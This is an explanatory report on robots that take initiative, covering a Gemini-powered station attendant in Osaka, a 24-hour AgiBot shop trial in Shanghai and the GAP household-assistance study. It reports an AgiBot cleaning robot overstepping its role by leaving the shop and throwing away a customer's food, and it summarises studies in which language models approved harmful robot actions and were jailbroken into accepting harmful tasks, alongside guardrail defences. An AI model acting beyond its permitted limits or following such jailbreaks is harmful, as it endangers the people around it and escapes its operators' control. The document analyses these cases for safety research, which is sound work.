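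An earlier experiment, *Was that successful?* by Kraus, Schiller and colleagues, has the opposite strengths. It asked people to build a wooden key rack with help from a software assistant called Robert. Robert used sensors in an electric drill to distinguish seven activities, and started conversations that might prevent a mistake. After important steps, it also asked people to reflect on their progress. People trusted this version significantly more than one that only answered questions. The assistant responded to what people were doing, and they were handling real tools. But Robert spoke from a browser window and had no body, so the experiment cannot show how people would react to a robot approaching the workbench.

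### What a language model changes

Kraus and colleagues could film everything Kurt might do because they had scripted it all. This is impossible when a language model runs the conversation. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage one word or word fragment at a time. The robot's software sends the model a description of the situation, the conversation so far and often a list of actions, such as waving or showing a map. The model returns a reply, the name of an action or both, and other software turns these into sound and movement.

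Designers can have a language model write only a robot's replies, or they can also let it choose the robot's actions and even whether to approach someone, as in Bu and colleagues' café system. A robot that uses a language model therefore does not necessarily take initiative, because it may generate every sentence and still wait for someone to speak to it.

Testing changes in either case. A script with five questions and three possible answers to each has 243 complete paths, and a patient tester can play through all of them. If a language model has 20 plausible options for each of ten words, it can produce about ten trillion different sentences. The list of actions may still be short, but people can say anything to the robot, so nobody can list every situation in which the model might choose each one. (A short list does not make a robot safe, of course, since a fixed dance routine can still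 hit someone who stands too close.)

Testers have to rely on samples. If a robot completes *n* independent test conversations without a serious failure, they can be 95% confident only that its rate of serious failure is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 such conversations, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, a robot that talks to 200 people a day would have a serious failure about every five days. This calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the supplier does not update the model afterwards.

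There is little good evidence on whether people prefer adaptive robots to scripted ones. The *StretchBot* trial compared the two, but it had only three participants. Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, had 32 people do conversational tasks with a robot, a voice agent and a text agent. People expected more sophisticated gestures from the robot, which was good at building a connection with them but could also make them anxious. All three agents used a language model, so the comparison isolates the effect of having a body and does not test adaptive behavior against a script.

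### The station attendant in Osaka

On 31 August 2026, Osaka Metro began a public trial of a humanoid robot that uses Gemini, Google's language model. The telecoms company KDDI developed the robot with AVITA, a Tokyo firm whose president, Hiroshi Ishiguro, was one of the researchers behind the 2015 mall robot that showed people it was available. According to the ZDNet Korea article *일본 지하철에 '제미나이 휴머노이드'가 역무원 맡는다* (박, 2026), the robot wore a staff uniform and gave directions within the station, transfer routes and tourist information. It also displayed a code that passengers could scan for a detailed route map. Gemini was meant to detect a speaker's tone, pace, intonation and subtle emotions.

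As far as press coverage shows, the robot's role was to answer questions. News On Japan's *Osaka Metro Trials Humanoid Robot* describes it taking questions in front of the ticket gates at Umeda Station. When one passenger asked for a good place to eat takoyaki (octopus balls), the robot named a restaurant and said it appeared to be open. The passenger was pleased that it had picked a well-known one. Another person said that station staff often look busy and that a robot would be easier to ask.

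Neither 박 nor News On Japan reports the robot speaking first. 박's article describes it as receiving passengers, which could include a greeting, but there is no evidence that it picked out people who looked lost and offered to help them. The robot adapted what it said, but a passenger's question prompted it to speak.

A passenger who gets a wrong answer may find it hard to tell who is responsible. KDDI planned and ran the trial, AVITA built the robot and its conversation system, and Osaka Metro contributed its staff's knowledge of the station. Google supplied the model, Gemini, which KDDI and AVITA had begun connecting to the robot only in July.

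The schedule gave the robot 124 hours with the public, split between Umeda and Tanimachi 9-chome stations. If 20 people an hour had talked to it and nothing had gone seriously wrong, a failure rate of about one in 800 would still have been possible by the calculation above. That rate might be acceptable for restaurant tips, but KDDI has wider plans. When the company announced the robots in March, TelecomTV's *MWC26* (2026) listed medical and welfare facilities among the places where they might work.

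### Harmful instructions and the layers below the model

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) tested what language models do when asked to direct a robot. The models included versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Llama and Mistral.

In one set of tests, the team described people by characteristics such as nationality, religion or disability, and asked models to make decisions a robot might face, such as what facial expression to show someone, how close to stand and whom to rescue. The answers changed with the description. Models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. One model proposed that the robot show disgust towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish.

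In the other set, the team described harmful tasks and asked whether they were acceptable and whether a robot could carry them out. Models approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutches or cane. Several also accepted using a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers. Every model failed at least part of the evaluation.

No robot moved in these tests, so they show what models would approve, not how often a working robot would hurt someone. The team first released the work in 2024, and developers have since replaced the models. The discrimination results are particularly relevant to proactive robots because a customer may never know that a robot judged him untrustworthy and offered its help to someone else. If he had asked for help and the robot had treated him badly, he would at least have seen it happen.

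Developers reply that a language model does not drive the motors directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes safety in layers. Conventional controllers avoid collisions and limit contact forces, while the model assesses whether an action is safe in its context. The controllers are valuable because they work regardless of the model's output. But they don't account for ownership or consent, so they would not stop a robot from taking away someone's walking frame if it moved slowly and gently and touched no one.

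Experiments with physical robots support both sides of this argument. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey et al., 2024) describes attacks on three systems, including a robot dog already on sale. One language model wrote prompts to trick another into accepting harmful tasks, and the attacks often had a 100% success rate. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran et al., 2025), by some of the same researchers, presents a layer that checks the model's plans before the robot carries them out. A separate language model, which the attacker cannot reach, turns general safety rules into formal constraints for the robot's surroundings, and a planner changes any plan that breaks them. Under attack, the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed fell from 92% to below 2.5%, and the robot could still carry out safe plans.

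This is a large improvement, and it covers the walking frame case if someone has written a suitable rule. It helps less with a robot like the one in Osaka, which mainly speaks, because a check on movement will not catch a wrong platform number or an insult. The operator also needs to check what the robot says, and passengers need a member of staff they can ask instead.

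## Six shop robots in Shanghai: too little initiative and too much

Six humanoid robots worked in a convenience store in Shanghai's Xuhui district from 10 a.m. on 2 November 2026 until 10 a.m. the next day, while the store stayed open to customers. Their maker, AgiBot, streamed the whole shift live. The station attendant in Osaka mainly talked, but these robots also handled food, stock and rubbish, so a wrong decision could leave a customer without her lunch. Four robots passed the assessment at the end and two failed. By most accounts, one of the two took too little initiative and the other took too much.

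### The shop, the shifts and the software

All six robots were G2s, a model with a human-like torso and arms on a wheeled base. Each had a nickname and a job. Ahao greeted customers, Huobao fetched and packed goods, Kasha made coffee, Dingjiang served hot food, Juanwang patrolled and refilled the shelves, and Lengjie cleared tables.

*全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), from the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元), lists four shifts: a lunch peak from 13:00 to 14:25, an evening peak from 19:00 to 20:00, a night shift from 22:00 to 06:55 and a breakfast peak from 07:00 to 09:00. At night the robots had no human manager beside them. According to 东方财富网's *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026), a well-known chain gave up an earlier attempt at unattended night work after its robots kept smashing glass bottles that were wet with condensation.

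A program called Genie Master, which AgiBot had released six days earlier, assigned work to all six robots. Jiemian News (2026), in *在便利店“打工”的机器人还要接受更多现实考验*, describes it as their shared brain. The program considered which orders were urgent, what each robot was doing and how much room the shop had. When two jobs needed the same stretch of shelf, it scheduled them at different times. If a robot broke down or fell behind, it checked whether another robot had the right gripper, skill and time, then reassigned the job or called in a person.

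This arrangement makes it hard to tell which part of the system took the initiative. A robot may refill a shelf because it has detected a gap or because Genie Master has sent it there, and a customer would see the same thing either way. The robots also had standing roles. Juanwang's was to fill gaps, which took less initiative than guessing what a stranger in a lobby wants.

Invited guests deliberately made the work harder. 徐晓风 (2026), who followed the stream for the Yangtse Evening Post in *会吐槽“工作好难”还会调侃回应刁难*, describes them asking for sugar-free cola that looked almost identical to the ordinary kind, jumbling a rack of chewing gum and blocking the robots' way with their bodies and a box. The robots coped with all three. Someone also shook a container while a robot was trying to pick food out of it, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store*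 (2026). These tricks tested recognition, grip and steering, but not whether a robot would leave something alone when it should. The cleaning robot's mistakes all arose from ordinary things: a wooden table, a full bin and somebody's food.

### What the company counted

The robots completed 1,730 tasks, according to the company's own statistics, cited in *机器人便利店24小时营业，在真实场景中学习成长* (孙 and 游, 2026). AgiBot had also released counts partway through, which appear in 东方财富网's *智元6台精灵G2便利店在岗4.5小时 累计完成337项任务* (2026). Comparing these counts gives the robots' pace before and after 14:30 on the first day.

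| Task | First 4.5 hours | All 24 hours | Per hour, first 4.5 hours | Per hour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting or serving customers | 116 | 683 | 26 | 29 |
| Fetching and delivering goods | 84 | 369 | 19 | 15 |
| Restocking and patrolling shelves | 27 | 277 | 6 | 13 |
| Making coffee | 30 | 147 | 7 | 6 |
| Serving hot food and breakfasts | 40 | 126 | 9 | 4 |
| Clearing tables | 40 | 128 | 9 | 5 |
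| Total | 337 | 1,730 | 75 | 71 |

Greetings and customer service make up 39.5% of the total. Łysoń (2026), in *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu*, points out that they are hard to compare with physically picking up goods. They are also weak evidence about initiative, because none of the accounts explains how Ahao decided whom to greet.

Restocking and patrolling was the only physical work that sped up, and its pace more than doubled. Quiet hours at night may have left more time for it. But the category counts both refilling a shelf and just looking at one, so the count could have risen without the robots restocking any more shelves.

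AgiBot had the figures that would settle such questions. Ren Guanghui, a vice president of its research centre, told reporters that the team tracked success rates, first-attempt success, response times, recovery times and how often people took over. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) reports this list but gives only task counts as results. The published results of an earlier livestream from a factory in Nanchang did include a success rate of 99.97% over 64,828 operations, according to 潘哥's *第一批打工的人形机器人，有的已经失业了* (2026).

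The counts don't show how long each robot worked either. In the G2's user manual, AGIBOT (2026) puts battery life at about four hours, so a robot would need about five fresh sets of batteries to work for 24 hours without stopping to charge. A full charge takes about two hours at the supplied charger's maximum power. Automatic battery swapping was still only planned, according to 人民網日本語版's *エンボディドAIロボットが上海のコンビニで「試験勤務」* (2026), so either people changed the batteries or the robots spent part of the day plugged in.

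The trial was a publicity event as well as a test. Twelve days before it began, 紫牛新闻's *智元“ AI WAVE”定档10月22日* (2026) announced it as the last stop in a series of seven product launches. A presenter played the head of human resources, and influencers played awkward customers. The trial covered one shop for one day, with one robot in each job and no human staff for comparison, so it can show that certain mistakes happen but not how often they would happen elsewhere.

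### The robot that waited

Juanwang, the shelf robot, failed by omission, meaning that it didn't do something useful that its job called for. 潘哥 reports that when a gap appeared on a shelf, the robot waited for an instruction instead of filling it as a human clerk would. Gasgoo reports that it seldom acted proactively and could not keep up with the shop.

At 22:53 on the first evening, with eleven hours left, 徐晓风 had reported almost the opposite, that the shelf robot detected a gap and began restocking without a reminder.

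Both reports could be true if the instruction came from Genie Master, because the robot would then have waited for an instruction without needing a human prompt. For example, 新智元 describes Juanwang spotting that a guest had swapped some packets of chewing gum and correcting the mistake under Genie Master's direction. The robot may also have filled some gaps and left others empty. A reporter can see a robot refill a shelf but may not notice the shelves it passes by, so judging omissions requires a record of when each gap opened and how long it lasted.

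The earlier report may also be partly based on AgiBot's publicity. It mentions that the robots practise on their own when idle late at night, which Jiemian News attributes to the company. The later verdict is not entirely independent of the show either. Juanwang may well have been slow, but the verdict also matched the character it had been given. Its name, 倦王, means roughly "king of weariness", and it had that name before the assessment ended. 新智元 lists its character as a shelf stacker who slacks off.

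Juanwang needed standing permission to fill any gap it saw. Requiring it to ask first would not have helped, since a robot that asks before filling each gap would behave much like the one that failed. But a robot with standing permission would sometimes get in the way. A G2 is 64 centimetres wide and needs a passage of at least 85 centimetres, and the whole shop covers less than 100 square metres. Ren warned that restocking could block a collection point and delay a string of deliveries. The permission would need a condition, such as no customer at the shelf and no order waiting in that aisle. The robot would then leave some gaps open during the lunch peak, when customers wanted the goods.

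AgiBot's technicians tried something simpler on another robot, Huobao. They told viewers it had been slacking, so they had given it a timed patrol. A timer prevents long neglect, but the robot is only following a script. If a robot patrols every 30 minutes, a shelf gap that opens at a random moment goes unnoticed for 15 minutes on average, and the robot inspects full shelves as often as empty ones.

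### The robot that went too far

Lengjie, the cleaning robot, overreached, acting beyond what its role or evidence justified. 潘哥 lists three mistakes. The robot mistook the grain of a wooden table for a coffee stain and kept scrubbing. When its bin was full, it left the shop to look for another. It also nearly threw away food that a customer had left on a table.

The scrubbing was the least serious problem and was mainly a perception error, although 徐晓风 had reported that the robots could tell a surface pattern from a spill. A robot can catch this error by comparing the table before and after it wipes. If two wipes change nothing, it should stop and flag the spot. Some real, dried-on stains would then stay until a person dealt with them, which seems a small loss. Asking permission before every wipe would take up far more staff time than the occasional wasted scrub.

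Leaving the shop was more serious. According to TechSpot, it happened during night duty, when the robots had no manager beside them. A G2 weighs 185 kilograms, can travel at 1.5 metres per second and, according to its manual, should be used indoors. But if this account of its reasoning is right, the robot's thinking was sensible but incomplete, since shopkeepers would probably thank a human cleaner for finding another bin.

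A boundary at the door would have kept the robot inside, but it would also rule out useful errands, even to a bin two metres from the entrance, unless the deployer had approved the route. The robot would still have a full bin to deal with, so it would need a fallback, such as messaging a person, leaving the bag beside the bin and going on wiping tables. If nobody answered during the night, the rubbish would stay there until morning.

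Whether a boundary would work also depends on why the robot left. Gasgoo says it drifted off its planned route and blames poor "positional stability", which sounds more like a navigation fault than a decision to find a bin. If the robot was wrong about its position, a boundary drawn on its own map might not stop it. A separate sensor at the doorway could stop it in either case.

Accounts of the third mistake conflict. 潘哥 writes that Lengjie almost threw the food away, whereas 新智元, which followed the full stream, reports that it did throw the food away and lost points. The difference matters to the customer because a shop can reshelve a misplaced packet but can't return binned food to the table.

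A robot should check whether it could be wrong before it does anything it cannot undo, and ask someone when the doubt is large enough. If throwing away food someone wants is 50 times as bad as asking a needless question, the robot should ask whenever the chance that the food is still wanted exceeds one in 50. It would ask about a half-eaten bun but might not ask about an empty cup. If one table in four needed a question, a robot clearing 128 tables a day would ask 32 times.

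Asking works only when the owner is there to answer. A customer who has gone back to the counter for a drink may return to find the table cleared. The robot could move items it is unsure about to a tray and wait 15 minutes before throwing them away, so the customer could still get them back. Tables would take longer to clear, and the shop would need a hygienic place to keep the leftovers.

Genie Master's learning system might not learn this rule on its own. It collects successes and failures from each day's work and stores lessons for later. The example 新智元 gives is to use the wrist camera when something hides a small target, which improves how a robot carries out a task. But the cleaning robot finished a table when it judged that no rubbish was left, so a table cleared of somebody's lunch passed its test. A person would have to record the objection before the system could learn from it.

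The other robots made clumsier mistakes and passed. Dingjiang tore a steamed bun and dropped corn on the floor, and Kasha failed to update the status of an order during a busy period. The two that failed had trouble judging when or where to act. They were the same model and shared the same scheduling software, so raising the level of initiative for all six might have helped Juanwang while making Lengjie worse. Setting the level separately for each kind of action would be better. Staff can easily move a packet that a robot has put on the wrong shelf, so the robot can stock shelves freely. It should have much less freedom to throw things away or go outside. How much less depends on how much harm wrong help does. Patel and Chernova measured this in a simulated home, but AgiBot's counts do not show it.

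### Who could step in

People had several ways to intervene. The G2 has an emergency stop button that cuts power to its joints, and a detachable tablet for operating it. With extra equipment, a remote operator can also take over and control several robots in turn. Genie Master could call for human help. Technical experts attended the trial as "mentors", although 新智元 does not say whether they stayed all night.

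Customers had fewer ways to intervene. None of the accounts mentions anyone showing them the stop button, or explains whether the cleaning robot would have responded to "I'm still eating that". The manual tells people not to interfere with the robot's movements, which is sound advice near a heavy machine but leaves customers without a gentle way to keep their food. Jiemian News also warns that customers may step into a robot's working area and that curious children may touch the robot.

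There is little evidence that anyone intervened. According to 东方财富网, the trial required the robots to work without human demonstrations or manual adjustment on site. Technicians changed at least one robot's behaviour when they gave Huobao its timed patrol, but 新智元 does not report whether they did so before or during the 24 hours. Ren's team measured how often people took over, which suggests that it expected some takeovers. Łysoń notes that AgiBot has not released full, independently verified figures on human intervention or downtime.

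The cleaning robot's trip outside is the case where intervention seems most likely. The accounts do not record how far it went, who noticed, or whether it returned by itself, under remote control or after someone pressed the stop button.

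## A simulated home robot that anticipates what people need

AgiBot counted what its robots did in the shop, but not how much work they saved people or created for them. Patel and Chernova propose a way to measure both. They formally define useful initiative and present GAP (Grounding, Anticipation, and Planning), a program that decides which household objects to move without being asked. They test it on simulated people who can put the objects back.

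### What the robot's help is worth

Suppose a woman lives with a robot that moves objects around her home. During the day she pursues goals such as eating breakfast or watering the plants. Each goal she completes has a value, which depends on the state of the home and on things the robot cannot observe, such as how hungry or tired she is. Each of her actions has a cost, which covers her effort, the resources she uses and how much she dislikes the job. Let *V* be the total value of the goals she completes and *C* the total cost of her actions and the robot's. Researchers often set the robot's cost to zero, because its wear and electricity use matter little next to human effort.

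Patel and Chernova compare the day with the same day as it would have gone without the robot:

Δ*V* = *V* with the robot − *V* without it

Δ*C* = *C* with the robot − *C* without it

The robot's worth is Δ*V* − Δ*C*. If it saves her five actions that cost 1 each, but looking for a bowl it put away costs her 2, Δ*C* is −3. If she completes the same goals as before, Δ*V* is 0 and the robot is worth 3.

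The robot can also increase *V* by completing a goal she would have given up or by freeing her time. Patel and Chernova give the example of a busy person who always makes a quick breakfast of scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If the robot makes the toast and hash browns, the person may have time to make a vegetable omelette.

This measure is stricter than counting tasks, because clearing away somebody's lunch would count as a loss. However, it requires knowing how the same day would have gone without the robot, which is possible in a simulation but not in a real home.

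### How GAP decides what to move

GAP starts with a log of which object moved, when and where, such as a bowl going from the cupboard to the table at 08:10. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (2022) introduced this approach, on the grounds that a robot that can predict where objects will go next can also work out how to help. GAP adds a three-step account of why the person moves the objects.

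Grounding means working out the goals behind the actions. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, reads each day's log, divides it into episodes and names them, for example "cereal_or_oatmeal_breakfast". It can add, rename and merge goals as it reads new logs, and leave a few puzzling moves unassigned. Nobody has to give the robot a list of possible intentions in advance.

GAP anticipates needs by predicting what a person will do next. For each goal, it builds a graph of which move usually follows which, and how long after the start each one happens. It infers the current goal with a particle filter, which keeps 1,000 competing guesses and favours those that fit each new move. If a person takes out a bowl and oatmeal, breakfast becomes the likely goal, and the graph shows that milk and a spoon usually come next. A separate neural network learns the order and timing of past goals, so GAP can also prepare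 for goals the person has not started.

In planning, GAP chooses what to do about these predictions. It considers any move with a confidence above 0.1, then adjusts the move's score. The score falls if an earlier step with the same object hasn't happened yet. For example, taking a bowl to the sink scores lower before breakfast. The score also depends on whether the move would come too early and whether she has accepted it before.

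Patel and Chernova chose a threshold of 0.1 because it saved the most actions while disturbing relatively few. The formula for the lobby robot's threshold would give 0.1 if a missed chance were nine times as bad as a wrong move, although GAP's later adjustments make it more cautious than that.

### Why a good forecaster can be a bad helper

Researchers had usually tested such robots offline, by comparing their predictions with a fixed record of what someone did. Patel, Prakash and Chernova (2023), in *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance*, used this kind of test for SLaTe-PRO, which predicted at every ten-minute step which objects the person would move in the next half hour. Bartoli, Doğan and Leite (2024), in *STREAK*, used a similar test for a method that learns one household after another without forgetting the earlier ones.

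The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the robot's moves that were right, and recall is the share of the person's moves that the robot got right. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and ranges from 0 to 1. A robot with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.33 scores about 0.43. A robot that makes only one safe move a day scores low because its recall is low, and one that moves everything in the house scores low because its precision is low.

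In an offline test, the robot never moves anything. If it wrongly predicts that a bowl will go to the sofa, the bowl is still in the cupboard at the next step. In a closed-loop test, the robot puts the bowl on the sofa, the person reacts, and the robot has to continue from there.

Patel and Chernova built a closed-loop test in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activity. It uses three households from HOMER+, a set of routines that the SLaTe-PRO team had assembled from crowdsourced descriptions of daily life. They gave each household two kinds of simulated person:

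- The scripted user keeps to her routine. She skips any move the robot has already made and fetches misplaced objects when she needs them.
- The language-model user, played by gpt-4o-mini, sees the day so far and her plans for the next two hours. When the robot does something she had not planned, she can accept it, undo it or redirect the object to where she needs it.

STREAK forecast better than SLaTe-PRO offline, with an F1 of 0.677 against 0.634. With the scripted user, STREAK scored 0.296 and SLaTe-PRO 0.264. But with the language-model user, which reacted most, STREAK scored only 0.002 and SLaTe-PRO 0.216. Patel and Chernova are two of SLaTe-PRO's three creators, so they were partly criticising their own earlier test.

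They attribute the fall partly to errors that lead to more errors. A misplaced bowl puts the home in a state that the robot did not encounter in training, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Suppose a robot starts with an error rate of 10% and each error adds one percentage point, so that after 90 errors it gets every step wrong. Their formula gives at least a 95% chance of reaching that point by about step 1,350. At one step every ten minutes from six in the morning to midnight, that takes less than two weeks. However, the proof assumes that the error rate never falls, and it could fall when a person puts the bowl back, because this returns the home to a state that the robot encountered in training.

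Some of the fall in score comes from the change of test. A perfect forecaster would score 1 offline, but an "oracle" given the person's future moves scored only 0.617 in the closed loop with the language-model user. It acted one step ahead, so it could not help with several moves in the same ten minutes. SLaTe-PRO reached about a third of the oracle's score. That is still poor, but the oracle is a fairer comparison than SLaTe-PRO's offline score of 0.634.

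### Whether the robot saves more work than it causes

Patel and Chernova also report two figures that are easier to interpret than F1. Net actions saved is the number of moves the robot spared the person, minus the extra moves she made to undo its mistakes. Perturbed actions are moves she still had to make, but starting from the wrong place where the robot had put the object. Both are percentages of the moves she would have made without the robot.

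The break-even columns are calculated from these figures. If an ordinary action counts as 1 and a perturbed action counts as 1 + *x*, the robot is worth having as long as *x* is less than the net number of actions saved divided by the number of perturbed actions.

| Method | Net saved, language-model user | Perturbed | Break-even *x* | Net saved, scripted user | Perturbed | Break-even *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
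| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 1.5 | 30.8% | 10.1% | 3.0 |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 0.12 | 16.6% | 11.8% | 1.4 |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | None | 20.3% | 48.3% | 0.42 |
| Language model alone | −174.5% | 62.1% | None | 19.5% | 25.2% | 0.77 |
| Oracle | 44.4% | 8.2% | 5.4 | 51.3% | 8.8% | 5.8 |

If carrying a bowl across the kitchen takes 20 seconds, GAP stops being worthwhile with the language-model user once a perturbed move takes 30 seconds longer than usual. For SLaTe-PRO, the limit is about two extra seconds. Opening a few wrong cupboards could easily take 30 seconds, so GAP's benefit in this simulation is modest. Bartoli and colleagues likewise argue, without having tested it on anyone, that people would rather a robot missed an object than misplaced it, because they have to search for a misplaced one.

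STREAK's negative figure means the person made about 160 extra moves for every 100 in her normal day. Patel and Chernova limited STREAK to two moves per step in this test, and without that limit the figure would probably have been worse. gpt-4o-mini did just as badly when given the logs and asked what to move, so GAP's success does not come from the language model alone. But gpt-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a current one might do much better on its own.

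GAP's results also varied little across the three households, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points in net actions saved. SLaTe-PRO averaged 2.1 points with a standard deviation of 7.5, so it may well have added work in at least one home.

Even GAP was often wrong. Working backwards from its F1 score suggests that, for every 100 of the person's usual moves, it spared her about 26, made her undo about 8 and interfered with about 12. On the 68-move sample day in the paper's appendix, GAP would spare her about 18 moves and make her deal with about 14 mistakes. It did worst when preparing for goals she had not yet started, with 53% of its moves right, compared with 62% for the goal she was already pursuing.

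### What the robot learns when someone undoes its work

A person can override the robot by putting the bowl back in the cupboard. This requires no button or command, and the person doesn't need to know why the robot moved the bowl. It happens after the robot has acted, however, so it works only for actions that people can reverse.

The same movement also gives GAP training data. The person may have put the bowl back because GAP predicted the wrong goal, acted too early or chose a place she dislikes. GAP cannot determine which, so it adjusts its estimates of all three.

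- **Goal.** GAP reduces the weight of guesses in which its own move had completed a step. If that step had a probability of 0.2, the weight falls to about one two-hundredth of what it was.
- **Timing.** GAP initially allows itself to make a move up to 30 minutes early. Each success adds about 1.7 minutes to that limit, and each move that the person reverses or replaces takes off about 3.3.
- **Acceptance.** GAP records how often she builds on a given placement of a given object instead of undoing it, and becomes less likely to repeat placements she rejects. It also backs off from a rejected placement for the rest of the day.

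The timing rule settles at the point where the user rejects one in three of the robot's moves, because two successes then cancel out one failure. Patel and Chernova chose this target deliberately. It lets the robot learn how early it can usefully act, but a user who finds that many rejections exhausting would want a lower target and has no obvious way to change it.

GAP's memory of acceptance also fades by 10% a day, so a rejection counts for about half as much after a week. This is sensible when habits change but less suitable for firm refusals. GAP as Patel and Chernova describe it has no permanent ban, so a user who never wants the robot to touch her laptop may have to refuse again every few weeks.

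The robot's acceptance record also does not carry over from one object to another, so rejecting a bowl on the sofa does not lower the acceptance score for a plate on the sofa. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant in the building game Minecraft that generalises more from a correction. In their example, the assistant builds the walls of a house too high, the player breaks one block, and the assistant works out the right height and removes the other excess blocks. Players therefore have less to undo, but such an assistant could also read too much into one correction.

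STREAK performed worse with the scripted user when Patel and Chernova deleted rejected moves from its training data. Net actions saved fell by 14.3 percentage points and perturbed actions rose by 19.1. Deletion might seem safer because the robot could otherwise learn its own mistakes as if they were the household's habits. But Patel and Chernova suggest that it makes the training data less like the home in which the robot works, where the effects of its mistakes remain. For example, a log without the robot's move would show the person collecting a bowl from the sofa, but not how the bowl got there. The robot needs a record of both its mistake and the person's rejection of it.

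Another of their experiments suggests that GAP learns something from these reactions. In one version, the robot only watched until the last five days, so it had almost no feedback. It saved the scripted user 36.1% of her actions and perturbed 16.0%, compared with 30.8% and 10.1% for the version that acted and retrained throughout. Patel and Chernova attribute the lower savings to the robot's effect on its own training data. But the version that acted throughout also disturbed her less, and it saves her more work overall if each perturbed action creates more than about 0.9 extra actions for her. SLaTe-PRO, which has no such way of learning from rejections, got worse on both measures when it acted throughout.

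### What the simulated household leaves out

The language model simulating the user had instructions to minimise the user's effort, and to undo a move only if leaving the object there would do harm, such as letting food spoil, or if the user had no foreseeable use for it. The simulated user therefore never undid a move out of annoyance with the robot or a preference for doing the job without help. Real people might undo many more moves, or give up correcting the robot and switch it off.

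Research on simulated customers gives further reason for caution. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people who brought airline and retail problems to an AI agent with 31 language models playing the same customers. The models were too cooperative and tended to change course quietly after an agent's error, whereas people pushed back. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to real users, gpt-4o-mini scored 72.1, while groups of real people compared with one another scored 92.7. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' success rates varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer, and GAP's test used only one model.

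These were customer-service conversations, so they do not show how far off GAP's figures are. The direction of the error is also uncertain, because an overly cooperative user would make GAP look better than it is, but every real method did worse with the language-model user than with the scripted one. Patel and Chernova cite earlier work to support using language models to simulate users and say the approach should be checked in studies with real users.

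The test also leaves out most of the value side of the formula. The simulated person had the same goals with or without the robot, so she could never use the time she saved to do something extra, such as making an omelette. The test therefore probably understates what a good robot is worth.

Giving every ordinary action the same cost may have the opposite effect. The robot can only move objects, and although the households contain knives and frying pans, a knife left on the sofa counts the same as a book left there. The score doesn't include the risk of the robot colliding with someone or dropping a hot pan.

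GAP doesn't penalize loss of privacy either. It assumes that the robot can see where everything in the home is, and its log reveals the person's habits. The sample day includes the toothpaste at 06:20, the television remote at 07:20 and a wine glass at 19:30. The test also has only one person per household, so it doesn't show how a robot that has learned one person's routine would affect others in the home.

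### Tests with real people

The closest tests with real people took place in virtual worlds. The assistant by Laidlaw and colleagues helped players build houses in Minecraft without knowing at the start which house they wanted. Players needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. Mistakes do little harm in a game, where a misplaced block can't injure anyone and a player can remove it at once.

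*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) describes a helper for a virtual home, tested partly with people controlling the main character. When the helper is uncertain, it chooses a less committed action. For example, if someone needs two plates but the helper can't determine which table they are for, it hands the plates to the person instead of guessing. It can also return objects that turn out not to be needed. GAP might cause fewer searches if it did the same, but handing something over requires the person to be there and have a free hand.

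Evidence from physical robots is thinner. The SLaTe-PRO team demonstrated their method on a wheeled robot with an arm in a staged morning routine. When the person chose cereal instead of the usual apple, the robot failed unless it asked first. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) describes a robot that ran on its own for about four days in each of eight family homes. It took a picture to check that the moment was right before giving a reminder, but it followed a plan made for each family and did not have to work out what they needed. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) reports 60 physical test cases. With the model GPT-6 Astra, the robot's timing was off by an average of about 4 seconds for warnings and 11 to 13 seconds for guidance and other interactions. Errors of this size matter little when the robot is fetching a phone but could matter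 for a warning.

Extra initiative from a robot is not always welcome or helpful. In the escape-room experiment in *When May I Help You?*, the proactive robot interacted much more often, but pairs succeeded more often, 93% of the time, with the robot that waited to be addressed. Participants in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026) often wanted robotic furniture to ask before it moved or closed a drawer, though they welcomed unasked help when their hands were full or during routines such as taking medicine. GAP moves the object first and finds out afterwards whether the person minds, which is the reverse of what these participants often wanted.

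Asking questions also burdens people. SLaTe-PRO could ask, for example, whether the person would have cereal that day, and asking raised its offline F1 from 0.57 to 0.60. It asked about 18% of the time, which would be about 19 questions over an 18-hour day. *PACT* (2026), which also relied on simulated people, found that a robot helps best when it asks only if it lacks the information to act reliably.

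A simpler way to correct a robot is to press a single button. Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success*, gave a robot waiter's customers such a button. Pressing it signalled only that something had gone wrong, and a language model inferred what. The robot acted only on request, but the customers and the mistakes were real. It completed 21 of 38 tasks without the button and 43 of 50 with it, and customers' average anxiety fell from 3.1 to 2.2 out of 5.

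Pressing the button saved only eight tasks. Without those, the robot would still have completed 70% of the second set, compared with 55% of the first, so about half of the improvement came from something else. Different people took part in each set, and chance may explain some of it. Anxiety fell even though most customers never pressed the button, which suggests that having a way to correct the robot was reassuring in itself.

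Some customers watching the robot closely at an event also failed to notice its mistake. A home robot is supposed to work while its owner is busy or out, so she may discover a misplaced bowl only when she wants breakfast, hours after the robot has counted the move as a success.

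## Care robots that speak first and meet a refusal

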